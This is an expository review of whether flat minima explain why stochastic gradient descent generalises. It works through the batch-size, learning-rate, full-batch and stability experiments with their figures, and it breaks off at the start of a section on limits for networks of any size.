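# Do flat minima explain why stochastic gradient descent generalises?

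## The flatness explanation and the terms it uses

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The aim is for the network to generalise, which means giving right answers on examples outside that set too. Engineers train most networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close relative, and these networks usually generalise much better than classical statistics gives reason to expect. A popular explanation is that the randomness in SGD leads training towards flat minima, which are settings of the weights where the loss on the training examples is low and stays low when the weights change a little.

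### What SGD does

The training loss L(w) measures how badly a network with weights w fits its P training examples, averaged over all of them. Its gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Full-batch gradient descent (GD) therefore steps the other way, again and again:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the step size. At each step, gradient descent averages the gradient over all P examples, which is slow when P is large. SGD averages over a small random batch of B examples instead. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, put the typical batch at 32 to 512 examples.

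A batch gradient equals the full gradient plus a random error with mean zero and variance proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size. Each SGD step multiplies that error by the learning rate η, so it adds a random displacement with variance proportional to η²/B. If we measure training time as the number of steps times η, one unit of time takes 1/η steps, and the variances over those steps sum to a total proportional to η/B. This ratio is the temperature, T. Doubling the learning rate and the batch size together leaves it unchanged.

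The word "temperature" comes from physics, but the analogy is loose. Sclocchi and Wyart (2023) point out in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent* that SGD generally does not reach thermal equilibrium before training ends. Above a critical batch size, the temperature T no longer governs SGD, and when T is low enough, the noise is irrelevant and SGD behaves like full-batch GD.

### Hinge loss and cross-entropy loss

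Two loss functions recur in the cases below. Take a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a network whose output f(x) has the sign of the class it predicts. The hinge loss with margin κ is

max(0, κ − y f(x))

With κ = 1 and y = +1, an output of 0.4 has a loss of 0.6 and an output of 1.2 has a loss of zero. Once every training example is past the margin, the loss and its gradient are exactly zero, so training stops by itself.

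Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes, labelled y = ±1, it becomes log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), where f(x) is the network's output. For a correct answer, an output of size 1 gives a loss of 0.31, size 5 gives 0.007 and size 10 gives about 0.00005. The loss keeps falling as the output grows but never reaches zero. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) that once a network classifies every example correctly, driving the loss towards zero requires its outputs, and therefore its weights, to grow without limit. In practice training stops at a finite point, so the size of the weights largely reflects when it stopped.

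### Many ways to fit, and why the usual one is a puzzle

A network interpolates when it fits every training example, with training loss at or near zero. Large networks can do this in a huge number of ways, and a toy model with two weights shows why. Suppose the model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the only training example has input (1, 1) and target 1. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit it perfectly. On the new input (1, 0), the weights (½, ½) give 0.5 and the weights (3, −2) give 3. The training example is not enough to determine which prediction is right. Which weights the model ends up with depends on the training algorithm. Gradient descent from zero changes both weights equally and reaches (½, ½).

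Real networks have far more freedom than this. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network with 1,649,402 weights on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the network correctly classified every training image and 85.75% of test images. When they replaced the training labels with random ones and kept the same training settings, the network again reached 100% on the training images, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what guessing gives. With the true labels, adding augmentation and weight decay raised test accuracy only to 89.05%, so these cannot be the main reason the network generalises.

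Classical theory guarantees a small generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss) when the class of functions a model can represent is limited enough. A class that can fit random labels is too broad for this guarantee to apply. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that when such a model generalises well, it does not contradict the theory, because the theory's conditions do not hold. But the theory then does not explain the result.

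Bad solutions are also easy to produce for ordinary data. Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus varying numbers of randomly labelled ones. Every network made zero errors on the correctly labelled images, but test error rose with the number of random labels. So both good and bad solutions fit the same 10,000 images, and something about ordinary training leads to the good ones.

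### Curvature and sharpness

The flatness explanation looks for that something in the shape of the loss around the solution. At a minimum w* the gradient is zero, so for a small move v the loss is approximately

L(w* + v) ≈ L(w*) + ½ vᵀHv

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along its principal directions. Unless another measure is named, sharpness means the largest eigenvalue, λ, of the Hessian of the training loss. Moving the weights a small distance ρ from a minimum raises the loss by at most about ½λρ². A flat minimum is one with low sharpness.

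In the toy model with squared loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the line of perfect solutions, where the loss does not change. Every point on that line has the same sharpness, so flatness cannot rank (½, ½) above (3, −2). Flatness can rank solutions only in models where curvature differs between them, as it does in networks with several layers.

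Finite-radius sharpness is how much the training loss rises, in the worst case or on average, when the weights are moved a set distance. Keskar and colleagues used a worst-case version over a small box around the solution, because computing the Hessian's eigenvalues for a large network required too much computation. They also found that around their sharp minima the loss rose steeply in only a small share of directions, for instance 5%, and was fairly flat in most others. Adaptive sharpness, another variant, perturbs each weight in proportion to its size, for reasons explained in the discussion of layer rescaling.

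### The two links

The static account is the view that SGD generalises because of the flatness of the minimum where it ends. It joins two claims:

1. The noise in SGD leads training to flat minima.
2. Flat minima generalise better than sharp ones.

After comparing training with small and large batches, Keskar and colleagues proposed that stochastic gradient descent tends to find flat minima and that flat minima generalise better. To explain the first claim, they suggested that gradient noise pushes the weights out of narrow valleys in the loss but not out of wide ones.

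An equilibrium version of the argument assumes that the noise has the same strength everywhere and that SGD runs long enough for its starting point not to matter. The probability of finding the weights at w is then proportional to exp(−L(w)/T), where T is the temperature. A valley of shape ½hw² has total probability proportional to √(T/h), so a valley with h = 1 holds ten times as much as an equally deep one with h = 100. T cancels from this comparison, so the flat valley is more probable by the same factor at every temperature, and the calculation gives no reason to expect a noisier run to end somewhere flatter. Temperature matters only when the valleys differ in depth. If the sharp valley is deeper, raising T shifts probability towards the flat one, because depth then counts for less relative to width.

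Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, make a far more careful argument of this kind, using a measure of sharpness designed to stay the same when the same network is written with different parameters. They prove that the long-run distribution of SGD concentrates on minima that are flat by that measure. They assume a particular shape and size for the gradient noise. Their own measurements support the shape but not the size, though they argue that their main conclusions still hold. The larger doubt is whether the long-run distribution describes actual training runs, which, as Sclocchi and Wyart note, generally stop before equilibrium.

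To test the first link, one would raise the temperature, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the final sharpness falls across different networks and datasets. Noisy runs that end in sharper places would count against the link. Runs without noise that end in equally flat places would also count against it, since something other than noise would then be producing the flatness.

If the second link holds, flatter networks should have smaller generalisation gaps than sharper networks that fit the same data. Counterexamples are a flat minimum with poor test error, or two minima with identical predictions but very different sharpness. Evidence that penalising sharpness during training lowers test error is weaker support for this link than it looks. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a quantity's usefulness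 as a penalty from its ability to explain differences among trained models. For example, weight decay often helps, even though the size of a network's weights can change a good deal without changing its function.

Even if both links hold, the explanation can still fail, because noise might improve generalisation by some other route and produce flatness as a side effect. Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023) argue for one such route in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*. In their experiments, the network takes longer to fit all its data with noise, and the weights grow more in the meantime. On this dynamical account, the course of training matters, and the curvature at the end point may play no part.

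### Why flat minima might generalise

The older of the two classic reasons comes from *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), which defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights that all give similarly small error and nearly the same outputs. Someone writing down a network from such a region can round its weights heavily with little effect on its error or outputs.

For example, a weight might lie between −1 and 1, with a loss that rises by ½hw² when the weight moves a distance w from its best value. If a rise of 0.005 is acceptable and h = 1, the weight can be off by 0.1, so specifying it means choosing one of 10 intervals, which takes about 3.3 bits. If h = 100, the weight can be off by only 0.01, so there are 100 intervals and specifying it takes about 6.6 bits. The minimum description length principle favours the model that gives the shortest total description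 of itself and the data. By that principle, the flatter solution (h = 1) is simpler and should overfit less.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also built an algorithm that searches for such regions directly. They tested it on a small noisy classification task with 200 training points, where no method can get below 9.27% test error. Ten ordinarily trained networks had test errors 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, while ten trained with flat minimum search were at most 0.25 points above it. This is evidence only for the link from flatness to generalisation, since the flatness came from an added penalty and not from SGD's noise. The effect of flatness is also hard to separate from that of network size, because the search switched off all but one of the 20 hidden units.

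The weak point in the bit-counting argument is the word "simpler". Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the length of a description depends on the code, and that some code always gives a particular model a short description. The classical theorems concern the richness of a whole class of models, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of a single model to good generalisation. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the chosen code suits the kind of data the network will be given.

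Keskar and colleagues sketch the other classic reason to expect flat minima to generalise better. The training and test losses are averages over different examples, so their minima are in slightly different places. Suppose the training loss is ½hw², where h is the curvature, and the test loss has the same shape but is shifted by 0.1. Training ends at w = 0, where the test loss is ½h(0.1)². This is 0.005 when h = 1 and 0.5 when h = 100, so the same shift raises the test loss a hundred times more at the sharper minimum.

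This is persuasive if the shift has the same size in both valleys, but that is not guaranteed. If the new examples instead tilt the loss, adding a term 0.1w to ½hw², the minimum moves by 0.1/h, which is much less in the sharp valley. The loss at w = 0 then exceeds the new minimum by 0.005 when h = 1 and by only 0.00005 when h = 100, which reverses the ranking. Which calculation is closer to the truth depends on how training and test losses differ around a real network's solution, which the sketch doesn't show.

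PAC-Bayes bounds formalise the idea by bounding the average test loss of a network whose weights are randomly perturbed. In Neyshabur and colleagues' version, the bound is the training loss, plus the average rise in training loss under the perturbations, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to the perturbations and shrinks as the number of training examples, P, grows. Flatness keeps the second term small, but it guarantees nothing unless the third is small too. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) optimised a bound of this type on a two-class version of the MNIST digits and obtained guarantees of at most 16–22% test error, against about 3% estimated from held-out images. These guarantees are loose but still informative, even though the networks have far more weights than training examples. They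 apply to the perturbed networks, not to the one that SGD returned.

The cases below begin with the first link, from noise to flatness, examining batch size, step size and wrongly labelled data. The next cases cover the second link, from flatness to performance on new data. The last cover settings where flatness cannot be applied in the usual way, especially hinge loss trained to exactly zero, where good and bad solutions are equally flat.

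## Whether the noise of small batches improves generalisation

The easiest way to change the noise in SGD is to change the batch size. A gradient averaged over 5,000 examples has about a twentieth of the variance of one averaged over 256. If noise leads SGD to flatter minima, and flatter minima generalise better, then a network trained on large batches should reach a sharper minimum and do worse on new data. Keskar and colleagues ran this comparison in 2016 and found both effects, which made flatness the leading explanation for SGD's success. Later repeats still found some benefit from noise but weakened the case that flatness produces it.

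### The 2016 comparison

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks. Two were fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. One classified the MNIST digits and the other classified sounds in TIMIT, a set of speech recordings. The other four were convolutional networks, the usual design for images. They trained a shallow one and a deep one on CIFAR-10, and the same pair on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

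Each network was trained separately with batches of 256 examples and with batches of 10% of the training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR. Training used Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight. It ran from five random starting points until the loss stopped improving, and average training accuracy was above 98% in every case.

To measure sharpness, they drew a small box around the solution in which each weight wᵢ could move by up to ε(|wᵢ| + 1). With ε = 0.001, a weight of 0 can move by 0.001 and a weight of 2 by 0.003. They then searched the box for the highest training loss and scored the solution as

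100 × (highest loss in the box − loss at the solution) / (1 + loss at the solution)

| Network | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Box sharpness, small batch | Box sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
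| Deep, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| Shallow, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

When the loss at the solution is close to zero, a score of 707 means that the loss rose by about 7 somewhere in the box. A ten-class network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of only 2.3, so tiny changes to the weights made the shallow CIFAR-10 network far worse than guessing. When the same network was trained with small batches, the loss rose by only about 0.29. The search ran for only ten iterations, so the true maxima may be higher. When Keskar and colleagues restricted the search to 100 random directions, the scores fell, but the large-batch solutions remained sharper on all six networks.

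In the table, a bigger rise in sharpness did not mean a bigger loss of accuracy. On MNIST the large-batch solution was 167 times sharper and lost 0.22 points of accuracy, while on the shallow CIFAR-100 network it was 9 times sharper and lost 3.13 points. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

They also plotted the loss along the straight line αw_l + (1 − α)w_s, where w_s is the small-batch solution and w_l the large-batch one, for α from −1 to 2. The loss rose much more steeply around the large-batch solution (α = 1) than around the small-batch one (α = 0). A curved path between the solutions showed the same difference. These plots became the standard image of flat and sharp minima, although each one covers a single path through a space with very many dimensions.

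Keskar and colleagues also tested when during training small batches matter. They trained with batches of 256 for 100 epochs (passes over the training set), saved the weights after each epoch, and continued training from each save with large batches. The large-batch runs that started from early saves ended in sharp minima with poor test accuracy, while those that started from later saves ended in flatter minima and tested better. They concluded that small-batch training first explores and then finds a flat region, where large batches can finish the training.

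### Step size and batch size together

The large-batch runs used the same learning rate as the small-batch ones, so on CIFAR their temperature T = η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, was about one-twentieth as large. In *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) argued that this ratio, rather than batch size alone, controls where SGD ends up.

Their calculation treats the loss near a minimum as a quadratic bowl with zero loss at the bottom, and assumes that the covariance of the single-example gradients equals the Hessian. Along a direction with curvature h, the gradient then pulls the weight back at a rate proportional to h, and the noise has a variance proportional to h as well. The two cancel, and the weight fluctuates around the bottom with variance η/(2B) whatever the curvature. Its average loss in that direction is ½h × η/(2B). Summing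 over all directions gives

average loss = (η/4B) × Tr(H)

where Tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If two runs end with the same average loss, the one with the higher η/B must therefore be in a flatter bowl. But the formula describes SGD inside one bowl and gives no reason for the losses to be equal. A noisier run could simply stay in the same bowl with a higher loss. Whether SGD moves to flatter bowls is a question for experiments.

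Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. They kept the networks that reached about 100% training accuracy. Networks trained with a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) tended to have a lower largest Hessian eigenvalue and better accuracy on held-out images. Networks with the same ratio had similar accuracy at different batch sizes.

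They then trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 while switching the noise between a low and a high level. Switching the learning rate gave 90.23% test accuracy and a sharpness of 10.96, and switching the batch size instead gave 90.24% and 9.04. A constant learning rate gave 88.17% and 19.46. On MNIST with 25% or 50% of the training labels replaced by random ones, networks that had memorised the wrong labels also did better on held-out data when the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) was higher. In that experiment, η/B had a moderate negative correlation with the size of the Hessian (−0.58).

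The scaling has limits. When Jastrzębski and colleagues multiplied the learning rate and batch size by the same factor, the training curves matched up to a point and then separated, more so on a smaller training set. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, reported that the relation may not hold outside the special case Jastrzębski and colleagues considered.

### Equal epochs or equal steps

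A large batch also means fewer steps per epoch. One epoch of CIFAR-10 takes about 195 steps with a batch of 256 and 10 with a batch of 5,000. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, suspected that the missing steps caused the generalisation gap. They found that the weights' distance from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of steps. With logarithmic growth, a run that covers some distance in 1,000 steps needs about a million to go twice as far. They argued that flat minima lie far from the starting point, so a run with few steps doesn't reach them. They assumed that flat minima generalise better.

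"Train longer, generalize better" (Hoffer et al., 2017) closed the accuracy gap between batches of 128 and 4,096 in stages. On a 44-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, validation accuracy was 92.83% with small batches and 86.10% with large ones. Raising the learning rate brought the large-batch figure to 89.30%. Hoffer et al. then changed batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values by their mean and spread over the current batch. Computing these statistics over groups of 128 examples instead of the whole batch raised accuracy to 90.50%. Finally, also training for 32 times as many epochs, so that both runs took the same number of steps, raised it to 93.07%. They concluded that large batches have no inherent generalisation problem.

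This does not make noise irrelevant, because the recipe restores the noise. Hoffer and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which batch size increased, here about 5.7. The noise variance per step is proportional to η²/B, so this leaves it unchanged. With the same number of steps, the total noise is also about the same.

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, attributed the dispute largely to differences in tuning and training budget. They trained 168,160 models and tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each batch size. Small batches did better when the number of epochs was fixed, because training took more steps, and large batches did better when the number of steps was fixed, because training used more examples. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where they could train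 until accuracy stopped improving, the difference between batch sizes was very small or absent.

They also criticised the 2016 design. It used the same learning rate for both batch sizes, which favours whichever size that rate suits better. It also presumably computed batch normalisation statistics over the full batch, which changes the training objective as the batch grows. Either choice could have contributed to the accuracy gap.

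Shallue and colleagues found something like a benefit of noise in one case. A 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs, reached their target of 25% error with batches above 16,384 only when they added label smoothing, which trains the network to give slightly less confident answers. Label smoothing reduced the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no visible effect at small ones. So a regulariser with no randomness could replace whatever benefit the small batches provided.

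The best evidence that noise helps by itself comes from *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Elsen and De, 2020). They trained a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 steps at each batch size, searched for the best learning rate each time, and always computed batch normalisation over groups of 64 examples. The table gives some of their results, with the temperature calculated from the best learning rate.

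| Batch size | Epochs | Test accuracy | Final training loss | Temperature T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 93.5% | 0.232 | 0.0156 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 94.9% | 0.058 | 0.0039 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 94.6% | 0.017 | 0.0005 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 92.5% | 0.019 | 0.0020 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 89.9% | 0.039 | 0.0010 |

The largest batch fitted the training data better than the batch of 2,048 but scored 5 points lower on the test set. Neither poor optimisation nor a shortage of steps can explain that gap. The result is also compatible with that of Hoffer and colleagues, whose large batch was 4,096. Smith and colleagues got 94.7% at that size, and their accuracy fell sharply only above 8,192.

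Temperature does not account for the pattern, however. The best run at batch size 8,192 had a quarter of the temperature of the best run at 16,384, but its accuracy was 2.1 points higher. This fits Sclocchi and Wyart's finding that temperature stops governing SGD above a critical batch size.

Smith and colleagues also found that noise helps mainly early in training. When they increased training time by a factor of 128 at a batch size of 64, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, but the one that gave the best test accuracy only halved. When they tuned the initial and final learning rates separately, the best initial rate stopped changing once training exceeded 400 epochs, while the best final rate kept falling. Runs with more noise at the start and less at the end did best. This fits the dynamical account, but a defender of the static account can answer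 that early noise selects a flat region and later training with less noise settles into it, much as in the experiment with saved weights.

Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, increased the noise without changing the learning rate or the batch size, and reported that large batches with enhanced noise generalised better than small batches.

### Training with no batch noise at all

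In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at every step. Their SGD baseline, an 18-layer network trained with batches of 128, reached 95.70% validation accuracy after 300 epochs, or 117,000 steps. Full-batch training for the same 300 epochs took only 300 steps and reached 75.42%. They then changed the training recipe one piece at a time.

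| Full-batch recipe | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same 300 epochs as SGD | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, with a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Adding gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Adding a gradient penalty and doubling the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Computing the penalty over blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit, here 0.25, which keeps a single step from moving the weights too far. With clipping, the full-batch run reached about the same training loss as SGD. So 18 of the 20 missing points came from poor optimisation, and the other two were a real difference in generalisation.

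The gradient penalty closed that remainder. It changes the loss to

L(w) + (η/4) × average over blocks b of ‖∇L_b(w)‖²

where L_b is the loss on a fixed block of images. The formula comes from an analysis of SGD itself. Suppose SGD takes one step on block a and the next on block b. The second gradient is evaluated at a point that the first step has already moved, so it differs slightly from the gradient at the start. Averaged over both orders and compared with an infinitely gradual descent on the full loss, the small correction pushes the weights towards lower values of exactly this penalty.

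The main objection to the result is that the penalty does what small-batch noise is supposed to do on its own. The average squared block gradient equals the squared full gradient plus the variance of the block gradients around it, and that variance is the noise SGD would have had. The penalty therefore steers training towards places where small-batch noise would be weak. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes the result similarly, as a way to make some of SGD's implicit biases explicit.

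The objection is fair, and Geiping and colleagues largely share its premise, since they set out to replace SGD's implicit bias with an explicit one. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD raised accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, as one would expect if SGD already had most of the penalty's effect. But they showed that randomness itself is not needed. When they also removed the randomness in data augmentation, by fixing ten altered copies of every image in advance, full-batch training reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images.

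The penalty's relation to flatness is less clear. Near a minimum, the gradient at displacement v is about Hv, so the penalty is larger in steep valleys than in gentle ones. But once a network fits every example exactly, all the block gradients are zero and the penalty vanishes, however sharp the minimum. The penalty can therefore influence which solution training approaches but cannot rank exact solutions by their curvature.

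*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports 85.52% test accuracy for SGD with batches of 32 and 32.71% for full-batch gradient descent, and cites this as evidence that randomness plays a critical role. The full-batch network had not fitted its training data, though, so much of the difference may be an optimisation gap of the kind that Geiping and colleagues removed with longer training and clipping. The study's comparison of batches of 32 and 2,048 is more informative, because both networks reached 100% training accuracy and the small batch still gave 2.25 points higher test accuracy. The learning rate grew in proportion to the batch size, which kept the temperature T constant, so T cannot explain this difference.

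### When each example is used once

Most of these experiments pass over the same training set many times, whereas large language models mostly see each piece of text once. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (*Beyond Implicit Bias*, 2023) tested whether noise also helps when the data is seen only once. They trained an image network on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images, and a small language model on C4, a collection of web text. They also used ImageNet, where ten epochs with data augmentation stood in for a single pass. For comparison, they ran each task again with a much smaller fixed subset that was reused throughout training, such as 50,000 of the CIFAR-5m images.

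With reused data, the familiar pattern appeared: large batches led at first, then got stuck at a worse test loss than small ones. With fresh data, larger batches were ahead at every number of steps. Counting by steps favours large batches, because each step uses more examples, but it is the right way to test whether the noise of small batches has any benefit beyond their needing less computation per step.

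Vyas and colleagues then tested whether noisy training on fresh data leads to a different solution or follows the same path less efficiently. They trained one language model with batches of 64 and another with batches of 512, then raised the first model's batch size to 512 after 60% of training. Its loss dropped sharply and then followed the other model's loss curve, shifted in time. On CIFAR-5m, they made a similar switch from 32 to 512 and compared the networks' predicted probabilities on test images. The switched network's predictions differed from those of a network trained with large batches throughout about as much as those of two large-batch networks started from different random weights differed from each other.

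So on fresh data, early noise had no lasting effect on the function the network learned. The flatness explanation can therefore apply only to training that reuses data. In a single pass, each new batch is unseen data, so there is no gap between training and test loss for a flat minimum to reduce. Noise could still have helped, since weight decay, another regulariser, improved results on fresh data in some of the experiments.

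### Whether flatness caused the better test results

Changing the batch size changes sharpness and test error together. This fits the view that flatness improves generalisation, but it would also happen if flatness were only a side effect of the noise. Jastrzębski and colleagues varied the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B), which has the same limitation. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that changes either sharpness or test error without changing the other.

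In their appendix, Keskar and colleagues retrained the four convolutional networks with data augmentation, using random flips, rotations and shifts of the images. The deep CIFAR-10 network reached a test accuracy of 90.26% with large batches and 89.82% with small ones, and the deep CIFAR-100 network reached 65.88% and 63.05%. The large-batch solutions still had box sharpness of 469 and 271. Keskar and colleagues did not report the sharpness of the augmented small-batch networks, but described it as similar to the earlier values of 8.68 and 12.83. On these two networks, the large-batch solutions were therefore roughly 20 to 50 times sharper but did at least as well on new images. On the two shallow networks, large batches remained 1.1 and 1.5 points behind.

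Keskar and colleagues took the remaining sharpness as a sign that augmentation had not fully solved the problem. But if sharpness had caused the large-batch networks' lower accuracy, it should have fallen to near the small-batch level when the accuracy recovered. It fell by only about half on one network and a third on the other. The explanation could still hold if the box measures the wrong kind of sharpness, and correlation studies over thousands of networks have since tested many other kinds.

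Sharpness is only one of several things that change with the batch size. Keskar and colleagues found that small-batch solutions lay 3 to 10 times farther from the starting weights than large-batch solutions did. *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) attributes the generalisation gap to hidden units whose activations become nearly redundant in large-batch training. Any of these differences could cause the worse test results of large-batch training, or be a symptom of whatever does.

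The full-batch runs are evidence about the first link, from noise to flatness. Geiping and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction from each solution. Ordinary full-batch training gave a sharper curve than SGD, but full-batch training with clipping and the penalty gave a curve much like SGD's. This suggests that batch noise is not necessary for reaching flat regions, though the plots may be a poor guide to flatness, since a random line will mostly miss the few directions in which the loss around a sharp minimum rises steeply.

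Noise may still be enough to produce flat minima. Small batches gave lower sharpness in all six of the 2016 networks, as did higher η/B across the Fashion-MNIST runs. Keskar and colleagues explained this by noise pushing the weights out of narrow valleys. A simpler possible explanation is that, for a given step size and batch size, SGD cannot stay at a minimum whose curvature is too high.

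## The curvature limit set by SGD's step size and batch size

In a steep enough valley, a gradient step carries the weights past the bottom and higher up the other side than where they started. The learning rate therefore limits the curvature of any minimum where training can settle, and for SGD a small batch can lower the limit. This supports the first link, from SGD to flat minima, and does not require training to reach equilibrium.

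### Stability at a single minimum

For a single weight w with loss ½hw², where h is the curvature, the gradient is hw, so each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. The weight approaches the minimum only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires h < 2/η. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19 the factor is −0.9, and the weight crosses the minimum at each step but gets closer to it. At 21 the factor is −1.1, and after 100 steps the weight is about 14,000 times as far from the minimum as when it started. In a network the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so full-batch descent can settle only where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

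Suppose that half the training examples have curvature 0, the other half have curvature 2a, and all have zero loss at w = 0. The average curvature is a. With step size η = 0.1 and a = 15, full-batch descent halves the distance to the minimum at every step. SGD with a batch size of one draws a flat example half the time, which leaves w unchanged, and a curved one half the time, which multiplies w by 1 − 2ηa = −2. The distance therefore doubles on about half the steps and never shrinks.

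For a random batch of B examples, the batch's curvature has mean a and variance a²/B. On average, each step multiplies the squared distance from the minimum by

(1 − ηa)² + η²a²/B

The first term is the full-batch factor and the second comes from the differences between batches. The squared distance stays bounded only if the sum is at most 1, which gives

a ≤ 2 / (η(1 + 1/B))

With η = 0.1, the limit on the curvature a is 10 for B = 1, 16 for B = 4 and 20 for the full batch. A minimum within the limit is linearly stable for SGD.

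This criterion uses an average over many runs, which rare runs can dominate. At B = 4 and a = 16, exactly at the limit, a typical run still shrinks the distance by about 37% per step, but a few runs that draw several steep batches in a row keep the average from falling. The criterion still matters for real networks, because one such streak can push the weights out of the valley for good.

The temperature T = η/B does not determine the limit on a. Training with η = 0.1 and B = 1 and training with η = 0.4 and B = 4 both have T = 0.1, but the limit is 10 in the first case and 4 in the second.

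In this example, the limit at B = 32 is 19.4, almost the full-batch value, so increasing the batch size further has little effect. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) concludes more generally that smaller batches can only lower the threshold, and that at moderate batch sizes it is already close to that of full-batch descent. How close depends on how unevenly curvature is spread across examples. If one example in 100 has all the curvature, the variance of a single example's curvature is 99a² instead of a², and the limit at B = 32 drops from 19.4 to 4.9.

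### Equally sharp minima with different stability

The spread of curvature between examples can affect where SGD settles even when the minima are equally sharp. Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, built a one-dimensional loss from two examples, with minima at x = 0 and x = 1. The average curvature is 2 at both. At x = 0 each example has curvature 2, while at x = 1 one has 0.2 and the other 3.8. With a step size of η = 0.7, full-batch gradient descent can stay at either minimum. When SGD started 0.00001 from x = 1, it moved away and ended at x = 0. Near x = 1, each SGD step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 0.86 or −1.66, depending on the example, so the mean squared distance grows by a factor of 1.75 per step. Near x = 0, every step multiplies the displacement by −0.4, so the distance shrinks.

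Wu, Ma and E call the variation in curvature across training examples non-uniformity, and measure it by the standard deviation of the examples' Hessians in the direction where they differ most. In their analysis, a stable minimum has sharpness of at most 2/η for step size η, whatever the batch size B, and non-uniformity of at most about √B/η when the batch is much smaller than the training set.

Wu, Ma and E checked this on small networks trained with squared loss on 1,000 images. On two CIFAR-10 classes with η = 0.01, full-batch solutions had a non-uniformity of about 350. With batches of 4 it was about 100, below the limit of 200. The small-batch solutions were also less sharp, although the limits do not require this. Wu, Ma and E point to a strong correlation across their trained networks, where sharpness was roughly proportional to non-uniformity. On this analysis, the claim that small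 batches lead to flat minima rests partly on an observed correlation.

*A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) connects the spread to memorisation. A network might fit 100 training examples in two ways. In the first, it uses a common feature for all the examples, so each has curvature h along the same direction. In the second, each example has curvature h along its own direction, as when a separate neuron memorises each one. With single-example batches, SGD is stable at either solution only if h ≤ 2/η. But the sharpness of the averaged loss is h in the first case and h/100 in the second. With η = 0.1, SGD can therefore stay at a shared-feature solution with sharpness 10 (h = 10) but not at a memorising solution with sharpness 1 (h = 100).

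Chang and Khanna conclude that SGD favours solutions that rely on features common to many examples. That would be a good reason to expect generalisation, but here SGD favours the sharper of the two solutions. This preference also doesn't always hold, since a memorising solution is stable too if the curvature of the loss on each example is low enough.

### Limits for networks of any size

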